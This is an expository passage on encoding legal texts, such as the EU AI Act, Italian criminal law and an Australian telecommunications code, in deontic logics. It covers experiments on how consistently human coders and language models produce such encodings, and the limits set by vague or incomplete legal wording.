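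## What happens when real legal texts are encoded

Legal texts are a harder test of what a formal language can represent than the hospital robot's three rules, which are short and each require or forbid a single act. A sentence in a statute often combines several features that norm languages handle separately, and its drafters did not write it with a logic in mind.

### Secondary duties in the EU's AI Act

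The European AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets different rules for each category. Lawniczak and Benzmüller wanted to know what a logic would need in order to represent it. They read the relevant parts several times, looking for something different each time, and organised their findings in tables and mind maps. They found seven features and suggested a type of logic for each:

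| Feature | Example from the Act | Suggested logic |
|---|---|---|
| obligations, prohibitions, permissions | "shall", "shall not", "may" | standard deontic logic |
| contrary-to-duty obligations | correct or recall a system that breaks the rules | Carmo and Jones's logic, or system E |
| duties of particular parties | providers need a quality management system | stit logic |
| beliefs | a provider has reason to think its system breaks the rules | epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief |
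| time | importers must check a system before selling it | tense logic |
| exceptions | police may identify people by live biometrics only for listed purposes | non-monotonic logic, such as defeasible logic |
| vagueness | "strictly necessary" | fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true |

Article 20, which requires providers to act if their high-risk system seems to break the rules, is the main example of a secondary duty. Lawniczak and Benzmüller gave it the form of Chisholm's four sentences:

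1. High-risk systems ought to comply with the Act.
2. If a system does not comply, its provider ought to take corrective action.
3. If a system does comply, its provider must not take corrective action.
4. The system does not comply.

The third sentence is not in the Act. The researchers added it to complete the pattern, and they acknowledge that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". Under "must not", a company that withdrew a compliant system as a precaution would break a rule.

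Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded a version of this example in Carmo and Jones's logic, with informing the authorities as the required response. Their tools found the rules consistent and derived the duty to inform. However, the encoding simplifies the trigger. Article 20 applies to providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that their system breaks the rules, whereas the formula applies if the system actually does. The two differ in both directions:

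- A provider with good reason to suspect a system that is in fact compliant has a duty under the Act but not under the formula.
- A provider whose system has a fault that nobody could have noticed has a duty under the formula but not under the Act.

In the first case there has been no violation, so Article 20 creates a reparational obligation only when the suspicion is correct.

Article 36 involves a "notified body", which checks whether AI systems conform to the Act, and the "notifying authority" that supervises it. If the authority concludes that the body is failing to fulfil its obligations, it must "restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation as appropriate". The body's violation of its primary duty therefore creates a secondary duty for the authority. An "ought" operator that doesn't specify who has the duty cannot express this, because it leaves open the possibility that the body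 must suspend itself.

The same article also requires the authority to investigate if it has reason to think that a body "no longer meets" certain requirements. Under Article 30, the authority may notify only bodies that have satisfied those requirements. Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that, strictly speaking, a body then only has to satisfy them before notification. If it stops meeting them later, it has violated nothing, so the duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional duty.

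They also give a simpler reading, in which notified bodies have a lasting duty to meet the requirements. The later failure is then a violation, and the duty to investigate is contrary-to-duty. The authority must do the same thing on both readings, but a program that records violations would treat the body differently. The second reading seems more natural, and Lawniczak and Benzmüller describe the requirements as primary obligations of notified bodies when they discuss the case with two organisations.

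### Combining the features in one logic

Article 20 alone involves a secondary duty, a particular party, a belief, a time limit ("immediately") and a vague standard ("as appropriate"). A logic for the Act would have to combine all of these with exceptions, and none of the logics that Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried does.

They started with the duties of particular parties. As their tools could not handle temporal stit logic, they tried two ways of adding agents to Carmo and Jones's logic:

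- With a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, the logic could still represent contrary-to-duty obligations. The tools found models with up to two possible worlds.
- With a single operator that takes the agent as an input, an author can address a duty to a subset of providers. But this version struggled with contrary-to-duty obligations, and the tools found no model with more than one world.

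A model with one world is of little use here because it cannot distinguish what happens from what ought to happen. Both versions also leave out beliefs, time, exceptions and vagueness. DeoTEL, the temporal logic with repeaters, handles time, exceptions and violations, but as of 2025 it could not represent agents or beliefs.

### How well people encode statutes

Several larger projects have used defeasible deontic logic to encode rules, including Australian traffic rules, the building code and the rules on consumer data. Experiments that measure the quality of such encodings use shorter extracts.

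In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) taught the basics of this logic to 30 people, 23 of them lawyers, in a workshop. Only 14 produced accurate encodings afterwards. Those 14 then encoded seven extracts from Italian criminal and private law, each between 673 and 2,344 characters long, taking about two hours per page.

To find errors, the coders also turned descriptions of cases into facts, and a second team ran a prover on the facts and the rules together. The average error rate was 6%, and most corrections were quick. But Cristani and colleagues think there were fewer inconsistencies because the same people had encoded both the laws and the cases. They estimate that encoding all 832 articles of the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours for the rules alone and 2,813 hours with test cases.

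Two coders could write different rules that both pass such tests. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) examines this possibility using the Australian Copyright Act. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka encoded the same sections, following a set method for turning a sentence into basic statements and then into rules. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment, in which three legally trained people in Australia separately encoded nearly the same sections.

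This table shows how much of each encoding the coders had in common. The figures in brackets are those after the researchers had removed differences of wording by hand:

| What they compared | Earlier experiment | Groups in Dhaka |
|---|---|---|
| basic statements, without help | 4% (40%) | 47% (58%) |
| basic statements, with help | 58% (85%) | 89% (98%) |
| rules, without help | 0% (17%) | 18% (38%) |
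| rules, with help | 1% (39%) | 87% (97%) |

The "help" was different in each experiment. The Australian coders spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of statements and then worked alone, whereas the researchers in Dhaka monitored the students as they worked. The 97% figure may therefore partly reflect the monitoring. When the groups worked by themselves, they agreed on only 38% of the rules, even after the researchers had matched rules with the same meaning.

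Some of the disagreements have legal consequences. One exception in the Copyright Act covers fair dealing "for the purpose of research or study". One of the Australian coders treated this as a single purpose, and another split it into two. A court has considered research and study separately, so encoding them separately is probably safer.

These experiments leave a gap on reparational obligations. Neither the Italian nor the copyright study includes a count of the rules that concern breach. The copyright sections mainly cover the owner's rights, what infringes them and what is exempt, so the agreement figures provide little evidence about rules for what an infringer owes.

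### Translation by language models

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this encoding. The test used 22 passages about complaints from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, for which experts had already written 52 rules. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and DeepSeek-R1.

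The best models reproduced 36 of the 52 rules, or 69%, with both the conditions and the conclusion correct. GPT-4o had the highest share of correct rules in its output, 81%, when it received all the passages at once, but it wrote only 36 rules, of which 29 were correct. These figures somewhat understate the models' ability, because rules missing from the experts' version counted as errors even where the text supported them. The models labelled every statement correctly as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission.

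Most of the remaining problems concerned how the rules fit together:

- The models used different names for the same thing, such as "resolveIn15Days" in one passage and "resolvedBy15Days" in another. A prover treats these as unrelated.
- The code lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models made compliance with those clauses a condition, but no other rule ever established it, so the permission could never apply.
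- One output listed four circumstances in which a supplier may close a complaint, and left out the rule that it otherwise must not.

Horner and colleagues give no separate results for clauses on breach. They told the models to give each rule exactly one consequence, which excludes chains such as stay ⊗ alert, so the encodings cannot mark a duty as a repair.

More recent tests use larger collections of rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on American tax, immigration and housing law and on airline baggage policies. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. On the hardest tasks, the best results were 44.4% for numerical tax questions and 46.6 out of 100 for housing law on a measure that balances missed answers against wrong ones. Developers have released stronger models since the paper appeared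 in April 2026.

Classifying rules is easier than translating them. In *PolicyKG* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B correctly identified the type of 86.9% of 443 rules from institutional policies. A simple statistical method based mainly on word counts did slightly better, at 90.3%. Mistral's main weakness was permissions, 22 of 75 of which it labelled as obligations. *PolicyKG* attributes this to the word "may", which can express either permission or possibility. This mistake could be serious in clauses on breach. If a landlord may charge a late fee, an encoding that replaces "may" with "must" removes the landlord's choice to waive it.

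Errors of meaning are hard to notice when a program runs normally. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four translations by a model from January 2024. The testers accepted three wrong translations as correct. One was supposed to measure the distance to a satellite but measured it along the ground, so a satellite 400 km overhead would count as zero metres away. The model also left out time unless someone asked for it, which would be a particular problem for duties that arise after a violation and have deadlines of their own.

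*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes a way to make such unstated assumptions explicit in traffic rules. Before writing any Prolog, the model must describe the scene in ordinary language, including assumed details such as a line marking that prohibits drivers from crossing into the oncoming lane.

### When the language lacks a construct

Some encodings fail even though the law is reasonably clear, because the formal language cannot express it. The phrase "consider or have reason to consider" in Article 20 is an example. A lawyer knows it refers to what the provider believes or should suspect, but Carmo and Jones's logic has no operator for belief.

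A coder can get around this by adding a basic statement such as "hasReasonToConsider" and leaving a person to decide when it is true. The rule then has the right trigger, but the program can't infer from a failed safety test that the provider now has reason to suspect a problem. A richer logic could in principle make that inference, so fixing this is a task for logicians and doesn't require changing the law.

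### When the text is vague

A more expressive logic doesn't help if the law leaves a standard open. Article 36 requires the authority to investigate "without delay" and "with the utmost diligence". Temporal logics can express a deadline of any length, but the Act does not set one. A coder who writes "within 14 days" is adding a rule that the legislature did not make. The telecommunications code is easier to encode on this point, because suppliers must acknowledge an emailed complaint "within 2 Working Days of receipt".

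With fuzzy logic, a coder could write that an investigation after ten days was prompt to a degree of 0.6. Somebody would still have to choose that number and the minimum degree that counts as prompt. Those choices determine whether the authority has violated its duty, and so whether any further duty arises.

The Australian coders in the copyright experiment marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them. This is more honest than inventing a threshold, but an agent that has to act immediately may not be able to wait for the interpretation.

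### When the text does not say what the repair achieves

Legal texts often state a secondary duty without saying what happens to the primary one. Lam and Hashmi's sample contract gives a supplier three working days to replace damaged goods. If it fails to do so, "the Supplier shall refund the Purchaser and pay the Purchaser a penalty of $1000". Suppose the supplier pays both sums and never replaces the goods. There are at least three ways to encode the clause:

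| Reading | Status of the missed replacement | What the supplier still owes |
|---|---|---|
| the payments make amends | compensated | nothing |
| the payments are a sanction, and the duty to replace ends at the deadline | violated and not compensated | nothing |
| the payments are a sanction, and the duty to replace continues | violated and not compensated | new goods |

The refund probably replaces the duty to deliver, since the purchaser would otherwise get both the money and the goods. But the contract's clause on interest for late payment leaves the duty to pay the invoice in force. If a coder wrote that clause as pay ⊗ interest, a purchaser who paid the interest but never the invoice would count as having compensated for the breach. The two clauses have much the same form, so the coder has to know how refunds and interest work to tell them apart.

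The structure of a text sometimes suggests whether an obligation survives a missed deadline. The telecommunications code does not specify whether a supplier that misses the two-day deadline must still acknowledge the complaint. Governatori concludes that the supplier must, because the general clause requires suppliers to acknowledge complaints and only the subclauses set deadlines.

A standard coding method can also settle the question in the wrong way. Article 575 of the Italian Criminal Code reads "Whoever causes the death of a person is punished with imprisonment", followed by a minimum of 21 years. Cristani and colleagues instructed their coders to write punishments as chains of reparation, and one of them produced:

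⇒ O ¬death ⊗ basic_punishment

The coder had to add the ban on killing, which the article only implies. The chain also treats the prison sentence as a repair, so a murderer who has served it counts as weakly compliant, just like a borrower who has paid a library fine. The chain doesn't specify that a court has to impose the punishment.

A second rule in the same encoding covers murder by poison and ends in life imprisonment. No rule or priority in the published example blocks the general chain when this rule applies, so a prover would derive both punishments for a poisoner. A lawyer using the program to look up a sentence would probably notice and ignore the shorter one. For an agent that plans its own actions, treating imprisonment as making up for a killing is the more serious error.

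### Whether encoding distorts the law

Governments have become interested in publishing laws as programs, an approach known as "rules as code". Its critics fear that the program will replace the law. Australia's "robodebt" system shows the harm an encoding can do if it gets the law wrong. Legal errors in the system led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that people did not owe, and the government later settled a class action for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

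Another objection is that a program has to apply one interpretation from the start, whereas a statute leaves room to argue about what it means, and a court can settle the argument in the light of a particular case. COHUBICOL, a European research project on law and computing, warns against reducing legal rules to technical or commercial instructions for compliance. Horner and colleagues add that only courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, and only when it comes before them in a dispute, so there is often no authoritative interpretation against which to check an encoding.

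Many people who encode laws accept part of this criticism. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from literal translation towards methods that treat coding as interpretation.

Supporters of rules as code reply that writing a law precisely reveals ambiguities, which its drafters can then fix. In Lam and Hashmi's sample contract, for example, one clause lets the purchaser charge the supplier $100 an hour if the conditions in clauses 4.1 and 4.2 are not met. But those clauses set out the purchaser's own duties to follow the supplier's price list and to send an order on time. Read literally, the contract lets the purchaser breach it and charge the supplier. This is probably a wrong cross-reference, and a coder who has to specify who violated what and who must pay is likely to notice it.

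The reply is convincing for mistakes of this kind and for contracts that don't say what a repair achieves. A drafter could settle the question about damaged goods by adding one sentence that says the refund ends the duty to replace them. The reply is less convincing for deliberate vagueness. Legislators may choose "without delay" because a reasonable time depends on the case, and replacing it with a fixed number of days would change the law.

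The benefit also depends on encoding the text while its drafters can still change it. Someone who encodes an existing statute has to choose a reading, and the finished program may not show that there was a choice. One way to find such choices is to have several people encode the same text separately. After differences in wording are removed, the remaining disagreements show where the text allows more than one reading or where a coder made a mistake. Training coders until they all write the same rules makes their work easier to combine, but it can hide the ambiguous passages.
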